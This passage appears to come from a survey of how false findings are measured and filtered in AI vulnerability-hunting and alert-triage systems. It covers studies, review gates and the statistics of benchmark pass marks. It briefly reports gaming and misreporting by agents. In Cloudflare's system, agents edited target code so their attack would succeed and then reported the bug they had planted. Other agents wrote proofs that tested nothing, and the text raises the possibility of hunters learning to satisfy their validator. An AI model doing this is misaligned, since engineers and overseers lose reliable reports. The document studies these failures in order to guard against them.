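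How much this matters depends on what the system has to decide. A system that reports flaws to a maintainer can leave out every candidate it fails to prove, so it doesn't have to show that anything is safe. But a system that sorts through a scanner's alerts has to close the ones it believes are harmless, and a failed attack is weak evidence for closing an alert. Running the code helps with AWS's environment-gated cases only if the test setup has the same network policy as the real deployment.

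### Agents that filter a scanner's alerts

One way to test the claim that extra steps only repeat the same judgement is to give one model the same evidence with and without the ability to take several steps. Xiong and Zhang (2026) did this in *Sifting the Noise*, a study of agents that filter alerts from static analysers. Each agent received an alert and access to the code, and had to decide whether the alert described a real vulnerability.

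For this comparison, Xiong and Zhang used 50 alerts from five C and C++ projects, whose fixes came 10 to 12 months after the end of Claude Sonnet 4's training data. Two people labelled 22 of the alerts false. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 8 of the 22 as false. It recognised 21 when run in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model open files and run commands over many steps. Xiong and Zhang then added every file that the agent had opened in its successful runs to the single prompt, and the model still recognised only 8.

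So the extra steps did more than repeat a judgement, at least for these alerts. But many of the alerts were easy to settle by searching. When the researchers limited the agent to one step, it failed on 14 cases that it had previously got right. Of these, 12 were false alerts about unused variables, which the full agent had settled by searching for a place where the program used the variable. Judging AWS's samples requires working out whether a particular protection works, and a search may help less with that.

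The main part of the study used the OWASP Benchmark, 2,740 small Java programs of which 1,325 are safe. Four static analysers together flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. Claude Sonnet 4 cut this to 23.0% with a single prompt and to 6.3% in SWE-agent, which cost about $0.15 per alert.

Two programs illustrate where the gain came from. The first puts either a fixed text or the user's input into a database query, depending on whether (7 × 18) + 106 is greater than 200. With the single prompt, the model reported SQL injection because the user's input seemed able to reach the query. The agent calculated 232 and concluded that the program always uses the fixed text. In the second program, the code names a weak encryption mode as a fallback. The agent opened the configuration file, found that it selected a stronger mode, and dismissed the alert. This is a small version of AWS's environment-gated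 cases.

The same configuration also dismissed real flaws. When Xiong and Zhang ran it on the vulnerable programs, it labelled 314 of 1,411 as false alarms, or 22%. The errors were very uneven:

| Type of flaw | Share of real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection (running the attacker's commands on the server) | 2.4% |
| Missing protection for a cookie | 50.0% |
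| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing (outdated methods of fingerprinting data) | 84.5% |

The agent did well where it could trace a user's input through the code. With weak encryption and hashing there is often no input to trace, and the agent has to judge whether an outdated method counts as a vulnerability. It sometimes treated these alerts as advice on good practice. The 22% average is therefore of little use to a company whose scanner mostly reports one type of flaw.

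Agents didn't always help. DeepSeek Chat flagged 11.2% of the safe programs with a single prompt and 13.1% in SWE-agent. In 145 cases the single prompt gave the right answer and the agent gave the wrong one, and in all of them the agent called a safe program vulnerable. It had often looked for weaknesses that the program's label doesn't cover, such as error messages that reveal too much, instead of checking the alert.

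Xiong and Zhang also tried the agents on a sample of 50 alerts from real Java projects, most of them labelled by one person. OpenHands, another agent program, recognised the highest share of false alarms when it used GPT-5. On the 48 alerts for which the study gives a result, it dismissed 28 of the 30 false alarms but also 12 of the 18 real flaws. The study's headline figure for these alerts, that agents recognised up to 93.3% of false alarms, is this GPT-5 result. With Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands dismissed 21 of 31 false alarms and only 2 of 19 real flaws.

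### SastBench

*SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) is a harder test of the same task. Feiglin and Dar argue that fixed code is a poor stand-in for the false alarms that analysts see at work, because the fix may be incomplete or may give the answer away. They instead ran the free version of Semgrep's scanner on real projects and collected 2,438 safe cases from its alerts, which they treated as false alarms after removing any in the same function as a known vulnerability. For the real flaws, they used 299 published vulnerabilities reported after February 2025, beyond the training data of the models they tested.

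The best configuration, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt written by a security specialist, found 58% of the real flaws with a precision of 16.9%. Calling every case real would give a precision of 10.9%, the share of real flaws in the set. Feiglin and Dar's main measure is the correlation between verdicts and labels, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing, and Gemini scored 0.148. With only the relevant lines of code and no tools, it scored 0.072, only slightly below the 0.084 it scored as a simple agent that could search the project. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

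SastBench's labels are also less certain than those of a small hand-checked set, because some of the scanner's alerts may describe real flaws that nobody has reported. Feiglin and Dar checked a handful of cases that every model got wrong and found the labels were right.

A more serious problem is that the real flaws and the false alarms come from different sources. To test whether this difference reveals the label, Feiglin and Dar trained simple classifiers to predict it from a numerical summary of each entry, without exploring the project. They describe the classifiers' success as limited, but the best one had a correlation of 0.26 on the 603 cases held back for testing, compared with 0.148 for the best agent on the full set. A tool could evidently outperform every agent tested by learning what published vulnerabilities tend to look like, without working out whether any particular piece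 of code is safe.

Calculated from the published results, the error rates in the four tests are as follows:

| Test | Source of the safe cases | Model and method | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cichoń and Dmitruk | Fixed versions of vulnerable functions | Claude Opus 4.8, one function at a time | 55% | 29% |
| AWS | Samples built to mislead models | GPT-5.4, single proof prompt | 10% | 34% |
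| Xiong and Zhang | Small Java test programs | Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent | 6% | 22% |
| Feiglin and Dar | Scanner alerts in real projects | Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent, specialist prompt | 35% | 42% |

Xiong and Zhang's agent and Feiglin and Dar's had nearly the same job, but their FPRs were 6% and 35%. The models and prompts differed, and so did the code the agents were tested on. The OWASP programs are short, each tests one known flaw, and the same few tricks make many of them safe, so an agent that can do simple arithmetic or open a configuration file will correctly dismiss a lot of them. SastBench's cases come from real projects in 38 languages, where the protection could be anywhere or might not exist. A company could test an agent on its own alerts by having people label a few hundred of them and measuring both error rates for each type of flaw.

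## Do review stages inside a system remove false findings?

Reviewers inside a discovery system judge candidates written up by another model, unlike the agents in the previous section, which filtered alerts from ordinary scanners. These write-ups are often persuasive, and many of the candidates are wrong. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warns that a model asked to find bugs will find them "whether the code has any or not". The company still tunes its hunters to over-report so that they miss fewer bugs. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), also from Cloudflare, explains that the system marks any hunter that returns no findings as "shallow" and runs the task again. This catches runs that crashed silently, but it also adds another opportunity for a false finding when the code is sound.

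A finding gate has to remove false findings before anyone spends time on them. Some gates are ordinary code, like XBOW's checks for planted secrets. Others use models to review the first model's work. These are easy to apply to any kind of flaw, but they can make the same mistakes as the first model.

### Four rounds of attempted refutation

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a gate of this kind in detail. Over 31 days, Agarwal used AI agents to look for defects in seven targets, including the encryption libraries OpenSSL and wolfSSL, the file-system library libfuse and the C++ language standard. He worked alone on a standard model subscription and spent about $250.

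Several hunters searched different parts of the code, and each had to explain why its own candidate might not be exploitable. Every candidate then faced four stages:

1. In Stage A, one agent argues that the candidate is a vulnerability and works out how an attacker would use it. Two opponents try to disprove it, seeing only the claim and not the first agent's reasoning. The candidate survives if the argument for it is plausible and neither opponent can refute it from the code.
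2. Stage B has two agents arguing for the candidate and three against. One opponent sees everything written so far, one sees only the claim, and one, a stronger model, sees a selected summary.
3. In Stage C, agents test the candidate by running code. A candidate with a strong argument but no successful test can move on provisionally, with a flag, but no candidate goes to a maintainer untested. Agents also try to argue its severity score down.
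4. In Stage D, a model from another family (OpenAI's Codex, where the other agents were Claude models) gets a short summary and a starting point in the code, and criticises the finding independently. If it refutes only part of the claim, the candidate returns to an earlier stage.

Agarwal hides the reasoning from some reviewers because a reviewer who starts from someone else's conclusion tends to stay near it. Some evidence for this comes from outside security. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model's judgement moved towards a score placed in its prompt, even after the experimenters told it to ignore the score.

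### What a 79% rejection rate measures

The gate rejected about 135 of about 171 security candidates (79%). Agarwal was still changing the procedure during much of this work, so he also reports separate results for wolfSSL and the colour-management library lcms2, where he used the settled version. On those two targets, the gate rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83%, exact 95% confidence interval 65% to 94%). The review also lowered the severity score in 8 of 9 cases, which fits Stenberg's observation that reporters almost never understate a problem.

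The split between the stages is less certain because Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, without a second person checking, and merged several rounds of searching. He estimates that Stage A rejected about 63% of all candidates and Stage B about 42% of the rest. Those shares would account for roughly 134 of the 135 rejections, but he also attributes about 5 to Stage D alone.

A high rejection rate also doesn't show that a gate works, since a gate that rejected everything would score 100%. Two other figures would show it: the share of false candidates the gate stops and the share of real ones it keeps. Agarwal measured neither. The best evidence on the roughly 36 survivors is what outsiders accepted. His list includes four vulnerabilities with CVE numbers and eight merged security fixes without one, although the status of two of those fixes is disputed. That is about a third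 of the survivors, and some others were still under review when he wrote. (His headline figure of "36+ outcomes" is a different count, which includes corrections to the C++ standard.)

The gate's contribution to the success is also unclear. Agarwal's first OpenSSL campaign, before he had settled the procedure, used more than 80 agents and produced no CVE. About 15 agents working on libfuse produced two CVEs. He acknowledges that libfuse may have been an easier target and that he was learning as he went. He did not run the system with individual stages removed, and nobody else has repeated the work.

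### Ten endorsements and one experiment

The first OpenSSL campaign is the most useful part of the paper because the reviewers failed completely. They were examining how OpenSSL handles CMS, a standard format for encrypted messages. The sender encrypts the message with a one-time key, adds filler called padding to that key in a fixed pattern, and encrypts the result with the recipient's public key. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that if a program reveals whether the padding is correct, an attacker can recover the one-time key by sending the program many altered copies of the encrypted key.

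Ten dedicated agents, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, agreed that OpenSSL had a flaw that let an attacker tell correct padding from incorrect padding, and they gave it a CVSS score of 5.9. They reasoned that correct padding would yield the real key. But only the unaltered encrypted key decrypts to the real key. An altered copy that happens to have correct padding yields a wrong key, so the message fails its integrity check, and the attacker sees the same failure as with incorrect padding.

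A separate agent, starting afresh, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker had nothing to measure. The introduction to Agarwal's paper says that all 80-plus agents in the campaign endorsed the flaw, but his detailed account of the case mentions only ten.

This would have been very unlikely if the ten reviewers had made independent errors. If each one wrongly endorsed half of the false candidates it saw, all ten would endorse a given false candidate about once in 1,000 times. But the agents shared one wrong assumption, so adding more reviewers with the same assumption would not have helped. The experiment could test the finding without anyone knowing which assumption was wrong, because it compared two outputs that would have differed if the flaw existed. After this, Agarwal made Stage C mandatory.

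A proof that runs can still produce a false finding if it measures the wrong thing. An agent wrote a proof to detect whether wolfSSL leaked information about a nonce, a number that a cryptographic operation uses only once, but the proof was detecting its own calculation of the nonce. It would have reported a leak even if the library were sound, so a sham run without the library call could have exposed the error. Agarwal added a rule that every proof must measure the target's behaviour.

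In the fourth round of review, the agents also voted unanimously against reporting a real flaw, an integer overflow in the lcms2 function CubeSize(). An integer overflow occurs when a calculated number is too big for the space reserved for it and wraps round to a wrong value. The agents believed that triggering the overflow in CubeSize() took a file of at least 174 megabytes, and they saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver such a file. Agarwal overrode them and had another agent search the possible dimensions for a smaller trigger. It found one of 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw became CVE-2026-41254.

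The opponents were right that a 174-megabyte file was an unlikely attack, but they wrongly treated the smallest trigger anyone had found as the smallest possible. The gate has no stage that re-examines rejected candidates, so this one was recovered only because a person doubted the verdict. Nobody knows how many of the other rejections were wrong. Agarwal suggests adding an agent to revive unanimously rejected candidates, but he has not tested the idea.

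### Does a reviewer from another family help?

Agarwal's Stage D is meant to catch errors that models from one family share. It made about 3% of all rejections. It also found mistakes in 3 of 19 libfuse fixes that reviewers from the first family had approved, and three bugs that they had missed. That is a reasonable result for one extra review, but earlier stages made most of the rejections.

Other research suggests the gain may be limited because models that are wrong often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared 349 models on one leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture about 8. Choosing a reviewer from a different company with a different architecture would therefore remove roughly 14 points of agreement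 and leave most of it in place. When the paper tested models as judges, a judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Pavlíček and colleagues directly tested the effect of changing the reviewer, but on fact-checking rather than code. In their system, two model roles proposed evidence for or against a claim, an auditor judged each piece without seeing which side had proposed it, and ordinary code worked out the verdict. When they replaced the auditor with a larger model or one from another family, the verdicts the system issued were right 77% to 81% of the time, no better than before. Its errors also became no more independent of those of a single model judging the same claims. On 300 claims, a 9-billion-parameter model alone was right on 186. Replacing its answers with the system's verdicts, where the system had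 issued one, raised this to 195, while asking the same model five times and taking a majority vote gave 196. These were fairly small open models, so stronger ones might behave differently.

Even when one model repeatedly gives the same answer, the repetition is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed experiments that asked models the same question 50 times. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the graduate-level science questions, and its answer was wrong on 48% of those. Newer models would presumably get more of the questions right, but a gate that counts votes would still accept any errors they repeat.

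Letting reviewers talk to each other can make reviews worse. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one agent reviewed code changes and another criticised the review until the two agreed. In one case the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in, so the final review omitted the bug. Across 100 code changes, the pair had an F1 of 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer. Qiu and Gill then required the critic to say whether its objection rested on specific code, and the reviewer to cite code before keeping or dropping a contested point. F1 rose to 0.533 with the same model and number of agents.

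Giving a reviewer new information seems to help more reliably than adding another opinion. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (2026) describes a search for flaws in the software behind telephone networks. One agent compared each candidate with the technical specification the software is supposed to follow, which raised precision from 36.7% to 65.5%. Another wrote proofs, ran them and discarded candidates whose proofs failed. This raised precision to 75% by cutting false positives from 19 to 12 and, judging by the published percentages, kept all 36 real findings. The proofs for the remaining 12 triggered a real flaw, but a different one that the program reached before the claimed flaw, so the researchers counted those findings as false.

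### Switching the review off

Finding out what a gate contributes requires running the same system with and without it. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, made this comparison with an agent that attacks web applications. When the agent proposes a finding, a second model, the verifier, compares it with the captured evidence. Ordinary code then applies the verdict and limits the finding's severity.

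He began with a 15-run pilot and asked a model to attack its conclusions, which did not hold up. Among other problems, the program that graded the findings was a list of keywords tuned on the titles of those same findings. He pre-registered the next study, fixing the design, measures and statistical tests in writing before the first run.

That study ran the system 20 times on Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice application from OWASP. Ten runs used the gate and ten did not, in random order, each on a fresh copy. With the gate, the system discarded a median of 2 findings per run as false before reporting, against 0 without it. Median precision was 47.1% with the gate and 35.3% without it, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0087). Even with the gate, more than half of the findings in a typical run were false.

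The discarded findings don't seem to explain the whole gain in precision. A typical run without the gate reported 17.5 findings, of which about 6 were real, so removing two false ones would raise precision to only about 40%. The rest of the gain may be due to chance, or the verifier may have helped real findings into the report. For example, one flaw that let users give themselves extra rights appeared in 6 of the 10 reports with the gate and 3 of the 10 without it.

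The first study switched the verifier and the rules that enforce its verdicts on and off together. Moutesidis then tested every combination of the two in a pre-registered study of 40 runs on Juice Shop and VAmPI, another practice target. A model judged all 561 candidates, including the rejected ones, without knowing which version had produced them. The counts of rejected candidates below follow from his published rates and totals.

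| | Neither | Rules only | Verifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median precision on Juice Shop | 40.0% | 31.2% | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of false candidates stopped | 1.7% | 0% | 17.5% | 22.6% |
| Share of real candidates kept | 96.2% | 100% | 98.9% | 93.8% |
| Rejected candidates: false / real | 1 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 1 | 14 / 5 |

The effect came from the verifier. In 40 runs, the rules alone never marked a finding as false. The few rejections without a verifier came from simple pattern checks that always run, and the verifier restored three real findings that those checks had discarded. Moutesidis concludes that a builder who can include only one part should choose the verifier, and that the rules are useful mainly for controlling severity and keeping a record of decisions.

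Adding the rules to the verifier stopped four more false candidates and lost four more real ones, though with so few cases this could be luck. The full gate kept 76 of 81 real candidates. Moutesidis had required 95% confidence that it kept at least 90%, but the lower bound was 87.5%, so the gate failed his test. One of the lost findings was an account takeover that the agent had carried out. The system had masked a login header in the evidence to protect credentials, and the verifier rejected the finding because it could not quote the masked part.

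This gate would do little for the tool in the earlier example, which made 9 true findings and about 500 false ones. It would leave about 8 true and 387 false, raising precision from 1.8% to 2.1%. The agent was tested on practice applications, which are full of flaws, so it had a base rate that few real projects would match. On VAmPI, nearly every finding was real in all four versions, so the gate had almost nothing to remove.

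Moutesidis also lists six defects in his own controls, most of them caused by rules that worked as intended separately but not together. One affected a proven takeover of an administrator account. The agent had stored its proof as structured data, but the severity grader read a field that accepted only plain text. The grader therefore received almost no evidence, and the severity rule lowered the rating to mid-range. When an agent submitted the finding again with the proof attached, the duplicate filter discarded it. The log showed a skipped duplicate, which looked like normal operation.

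Three of the other defects concerned the system's records. One function copied login details into the raw evidence alongside a masked version. A switch meant to turn off the agent's memory stopped the agent from writing to it but not from reading it, so a test meant to run without memory had access to every earlier run. A coverage measure gave nearly 100% to a run that had used no active tool and nearly zero to runs that had extracted real data. The sixth defect was in the evaluation, where the grader saw only a summary of each finding and marked the finding false if its proof was stored elsewhere. For a while, this made the full system look like the worst version tested.

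### Who judges the judges?

In both of Moutesidis's studies, a model from the same family as the agent decided which findings were real. He has prepared the same material for a human reviewer, who has not yet checked it. A study by Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, gives a reason to wait for the human review.

ABSENTIA looks for missing permission checks in web applications, such as a page that shows any customer's invoice to anyone who is logged in. For each address the application answers, an agent works out what rule the application should enforce. It may report a flaw only if it can describe a request that breaks the rule. Duarte and colleagues compared this with a version that required only a type of weakness and an explanation. The stricter version averaged 77 reports per application instead of 119, and found 19 of 30 known flaws instead of 18.

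The evidence is mixed on whether the reports it dropped were more often false than those it kept. A verifier running on Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed 50.8% of the stricter version's reports and 40.5% of the looser version's. But a security researcher on the team, who checked a sample of 73 findings without knowing the model's verdicts or which version had written them, confirmed 42% for the stricter version and 43% for the looser one. Duarte and colleagues therefore do not claim that a human expert would see the gain in precision.

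If the human figures are right, the 42 missing reports were real about as often as the ones that remained, and the looser version would have had about 51 real reports per application to the stricter version's 32. Even by the model's figures, real reports per application would have dropped from 48 to 39. The true loss may be lower because several reports can describe the same flaw and the sample was small. The stricter version saved reviewers time, but it is unclear whether it removed false findings or simply reported less.

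*Heimdallr*, an AI auditor for smart contracts, has the same trade-off with its separate verifier. In *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), removing the verifier raised the false positive rate from 49.12% to 86.16% when the system ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing it also raised the detection rate with every model tested, so the verifier had been rejecting real flaws. The paper's explanation is that these flaws were probably of low severity.

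### Cloudflare and OpenAnt

Larger systems combine model reviewers with checks in ordinary code. Cloudflare's hunters must first state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses. This rules out findings such as "a user with write access to the database can write to the database". The findings then go through the mechanical checks described earlier, and then to a validator that can't file findings of its own.

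Cloudflare also treats a finding without a working proof as fake, and the proof must run against the unmodified code. The rule exists because its agents have edited a program so that their attack would work and then reported the bug they had created. Other agents wrote proofs showing only that a function for running commands runs commands.

Candidates that survive go to a second system, which uses a different model. It merges duplicates, then looks at Cloudflare's actual configuration to decide whether an attacker could reach the flaw in production. The published totals up to June 2026 were:

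| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the discovery system | 20,799 |
| Survived its validation | about 12,057 |
| After adding findings from another system | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as low-risk or filed against the wrong code | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

Only part of this reduction came from catching false findings. Duplicates made up more than four-fifths of what the second system removed, and the discovery system's reduction also includes duplicates and candidates that no one had reproduced yet. The 7,245 figure is the number of findings sent to teams, not the number the teams confirmed.

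Cloudflare reports that its validator's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11%, and credits better information from the reconnaissance stage. That is plausible, but the system also rewrites its hunters' prompts when findings are rejected, so the lower rate could mean that the hunters find more real flaws or that they have become better at satisfying the validator. Cloudflare doesn't claim a false negative rate.

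OpenAnt, an open-source system from the security company Knostic, reviews candidates by simulating an attacker. Korda and Evron (2026) ran it on eight open-source projects. Claude Opus 4 flagged suspicious functions, then played a remote attacker with a web browser and no administrator rights. It had to try several attacks and show harm to someone other than the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 then built a test environment for each finding that passed this review and tried the attack in it.

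| Project | Flagged | Survived the simulated attack | Reproduced by running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowise (AI workflow tool) | 129 | 85 | 64 |
| n8n (automation tool) | 118 | 62 | 49 |
| WordPress | 67 | 20 | 13 |
| OpenSSL | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| All eight projects | 376 | 190 | 144 |

The review rejected half of the flagged functions even though it used the same model that had flagged them. It probably helped that the model had to judge whether a particular attacker could use the code, a narrower question than whether the code looked risky. Cloudflare likewise found that models reason better when asked separately whether code is buggy and whether an outsider can reach the bug.

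The same restriction may also cause misses. An attacker with only a browser is a sensible assumption for WordPress, but OpenSSL is a library that other programs call, and an attack on it need not involve a browser. The simulated attack rejected 25 of the 28 OpenSSL candidates. OpenSSL's code is heavily checked, so most of those 25 may well have been false. Korda and Evron tested only the survivors and never ran the 186 rejected candidates.

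Of the 46 surviving findings that OpenAnt could not reproduce, 24 gave inconclusive results, 8 ended in errors, 1 was blocked, and only 13 ran properly without showing the flaw. Korda and Evron therefore treat 144 of 190, or 75.8%, as a lower bound on the accuracy of the simulated attack. This bound holds only if all 144 reproductions are genuine. A model wrote both the test environment and the script that reported the result, so a script could have confirmed its own behaviour rather than the flaw, as the wolfSSL proof did. XBOW avoids this by using its own code to decide whether an attack worked.

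A builder can test a gate the same way as a detector, using the vulnerable and fixed versions of a program. The gate should accept a written finding attached to the vulnerable version and reject the same finding attached to the fixed one. Mixing such pairs into the ordinary queue would show how often the gate rejects true findings and how often it accepts false ones, which a rejection rate alone does not show. This works only if the reviewers cannot look up the vulnerability or recognise it from training.

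## How is the pass mark of a benchmark gate set?

A benchmark gate for a whole system needs a fixed set of positive and negative controls, a measure for each kind of error, a preset limit on each measure, and a stated consequence for failing. For example, a company might let a scanner file tickets with its engineers only if it finds at least 45 of 46 known flaws and raises at most one false alarm on 46 safe cases. If the scanner fails, its findings go to a separate list for one person to review.

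Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes the common parts of public benchmarks as an isolated target, inputs that set the difficulty, tools for the agent and a grader. The benchmarks it surveys, including CyberGym and ExploitGym, count how often an agent succeeds, but none sets a limit on false alarms.

The tester also has to decide how to count a case with no clear result. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which tests whether attackers can get around security fixes in AI agent software, pairs every attack with an authorised action that must succeed. If the attack is blocked but the authorised action also fails, the software may be rejecting everything, so the blocked attack doesn't count as evidence of a fix. If the planted code runs but the harness can't observe its effect, the result is "inconclusive".

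A gate for discovery tools needs a similar rule, because a tool that crashes on a safe case also reports nothing. Suppose a tool runs out of time on 10 of 29 negative controls and reports nothing on the other 19. Only those 19 count, and they are compatible with a false positive rate (FPR) of up to 14.6%, so the tester has to rerun or replace the ten that timed out.

### Limits on both errors

A tool can pass a gate that limits only missed flaws by flagging everything, or one that limits only false alarms by flagging nothing. In the test by AWS, Mistral Large flagged all of the vulnerable samples and 99% of the safe ones.

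Antivirus testers faced the same problem. According to AV-Comparatives' *Spotlight on security*, the organisation added a false-alarm test to its public tests in August 2008 so that products couldn't reach high detection rates by flagging many harmless files.

The two limits can also favour different tools. In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written audit procedure that another agent kept revising. A revision replaced the old version only if it scored better on the same batch of known flaws. The researchers then froze the procedure and tested it on 371 newer flaws. Reviewers also checked samples of the severe findings that didn't match the known flaw.

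| System | Found the known flaw | Sampled other findings that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no procedure | 1.6% | 5 of 17 |
| GPT-5.4, evolved procedure | 6.2% | 0 of 25 |
| GLM-5.1, no procedure | 9.7% | 12 of 27 |
| GLM-5.1, evolved procedure | 11.3% | 13 of 29 |

A buyer would choose GLM-5.1 based only on known flaws found, but GPT-5.4 based only on false findings. The score used to select the revisions weighted correct discovery at 70% and reproduction at 30%, with no separate limit on false findings. GPT-5.4's false findings fell anyway, while GLM-5.1's stayed at about 45%.

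### How many controls a limit needs

A sample of 25 findings, none of them false, is too small to show that fewer than 10% of findings are false. The formula for controls without a false alarm gives an upper limit of 11.3%.

A tester can allow a few false alarms by using more controls. If the true FPR is f, the chance of at most k false alarms on n independent controls is the sum of C(n, i) · fⁱ · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to k, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i controls out of n. To show an FPR under 10% with 95% confidence, the tester sets f to 10% and finds the smallest n that brings this chance below 5%. The test then needs 29 controls if no false alarms are allowed, 46 if one is allowed and 61 if two are allowed.

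These gates rarely pass a bad tool, but they also fail many good ones:

| Negative controls | False alarms allowed | Tool with a true FPR of 10% passes | Tool with 5% passes | Tool with 2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |
| 200 | 12 | 3.2% | 80% | over 99% |

A tool with an FPR of 5%, half the limit, would fail the 29-control gate about three times in four. The same arithmetic applies to missed flaws, which are counted on positive controls. If a gate has 29 of each control and allows no errors, a tool with both error rates at 5% would pass only about one time in 20. A tester needs a few hundred cases to recognise good tools as well as reject bad ones.

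Comparing the observed rate directly with the limit can mislead when there are few controls. On 30 controls, three false alarms give an observed FPR of exactly 10%, but the true rate could be as high as about 24%. With thousands of controls, the gap between the observed and true rates is likely to be small. AWS's scored set has roughly 4,850 safe samples, so GPT-5.4's FPR of 10.1% is accurate to within about one percentage point. That is still too close to 10% to tell which side of the limit the true rate falls on, but the model would have failed the gate anyway because it missed 33.6% of flaws.

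### Limits for each type of flaw

A tool's total score depends on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a tool finds 95% of injection flaws and 20% of weak-hashing flaws. Its overall recall is 87.5% on a test with nine injection flaws for every weak-hashing flaw, and 57.5% on a test with equal numbers. Xiong and Zhang's agent had a gap of this kind between cross-site scripting and weak hashing.

The mix of flaw types in real software also changes over time. In the advisories that Wang, Ng and colleagues collected, SQL injection rose from 5.5% of the flaws published in 2023–2025 to 9.2% of those published in the first four months of 2026. Deserialization flaws, which occur when a program rebuilds objects from stored data, fell from 5.9% to 2.7%. A tool's total score on the older flaws would not carry over to the newer ones unless the tool did equally well on every type.

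Setting a separate limit for each type requires many more controls. Showing an FPR under 10% for each of ten types takes at least 290 negative controls, 29 for each. Even a tool with a true FPR of 2% on every type would have a 56% chance of passing any one of the ten tests and only about a 0.3% chance of passing all ten. A workable compromise is to enforce limits on the total and on the few types that matter most to the user, and to publish the counts for the rest. For example, a company that makes only web applications has little reason to reject a tool over false positives on memory errors.

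### Repeated attempts

A tool with a true false-positive rate (FPR) of 20% has a 33% chance of passing five negative controls without a false alarm, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. If its developer makes ten independent attempts, the chance of passing at least once is 98%. Repeated attempts also weaken a larger gate. A tool with an FPR of 10% has a 4.7% chance of passing 29 controls without a false alarm, but a 38% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Keeping that ten-attempt chance under 5% would take 51 controls, with no false alarms allowed.

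Attempts are seldom fully independent. Three of the models in Fort's FreeBSD test gave the same verdict every time, so running them again would not have helped. But developers usually change the prompt, try another model or add a review stage between attempts, and keep whatever passes. Some of these changes are real improvements and others just happen to suit these particular controls, and passing the gate doesn't show which kind a change is.

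This is why the tester should keep the answers hidden, as AWS does, and limit the number of attempts. With unlimited attempts and an exact score each time, a developer could work out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rises.

Fresh controls remove the advantage a developer gains from earlier attempts. Virus Bulletin's *vb100 procedures*, the rules for the VB100 antivirus certification, say that each new test should use the most recent set of files available. A tester of vulnerability scanners could similarly draw new pairs of vulnerable and fixed code from recent security updates.

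A pass applies only to the system that was tested, so a change to the model, prompt or tools calls for a rerun. Wang, Ng and colleagues found that giving an agent an evolved procedure raised the total number of known flaws it found, but in about 2–7% of cases the agent missed a flaw that it found without the procedure. They also warn that a provider may change a model without changing its version name. Users of hosted models therefore also need to rerun the test on a schedule.

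Scheduled reruns create the opposite risk, that a sound tool fails by chance. A tool with an FPR of 5% passes the 200-control gate 80% of the time, so it would fail at least one of twelve monthly reruns about 93% of the time. The tester should decide beforehand how to treat a single failure. VB100 lets a product fail one test and keep its certificate if it passes the next.

### Where the limits come from

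AWS's announcement proposes a minimum standard of an FPR and a false negative rate (FNR) both below 10%, but does not explain how AWS derived it. A caption calls this standard "generous", but whether it is depends largely on the base rate.

The formula for precision can be rearranged to give the highest FPR that a user can accept. If the user wants a precision of P from a tool with recall r, and the base rate is p, then

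highest acceptable FPR = r · p · (1 − P) / (P · (1 − p))

For a tool that finds 90% of the flaws, this gives:

| Base rate | Highest FPR for 50% precision | Highest FPR for 90% precision | Precision at AWS's 10%/10% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.9% |

AWS's bar is reasonable for a tool that filters another tool's findings. In Semgrep's 2025 study, 46 of Claude Code's 330 findings (14%) were real. A filter that just met the bar, at 10%/10%, would keep about 41 of the real findings and 28 of the 284 false ones, raising precision to 59%. The bar is far too loose for a tool that judges every function in a project. In the earlier example of 10,000 functions with 10 flaws, such a tool would report 9 real flaws and 999 false ones.

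The kind of control matters too, since a tool with an FPR of 10% on AWS's deliberately misleading samples would have a lower FPR on ordinary code. If only 200 of the 9,990 safe functions looked dangerous and the tool never flagged the others, it would raise about 20 false alarms, for a precision of about 31%. Whoever sets an FPR limit therefore has to state which controls it applies to.

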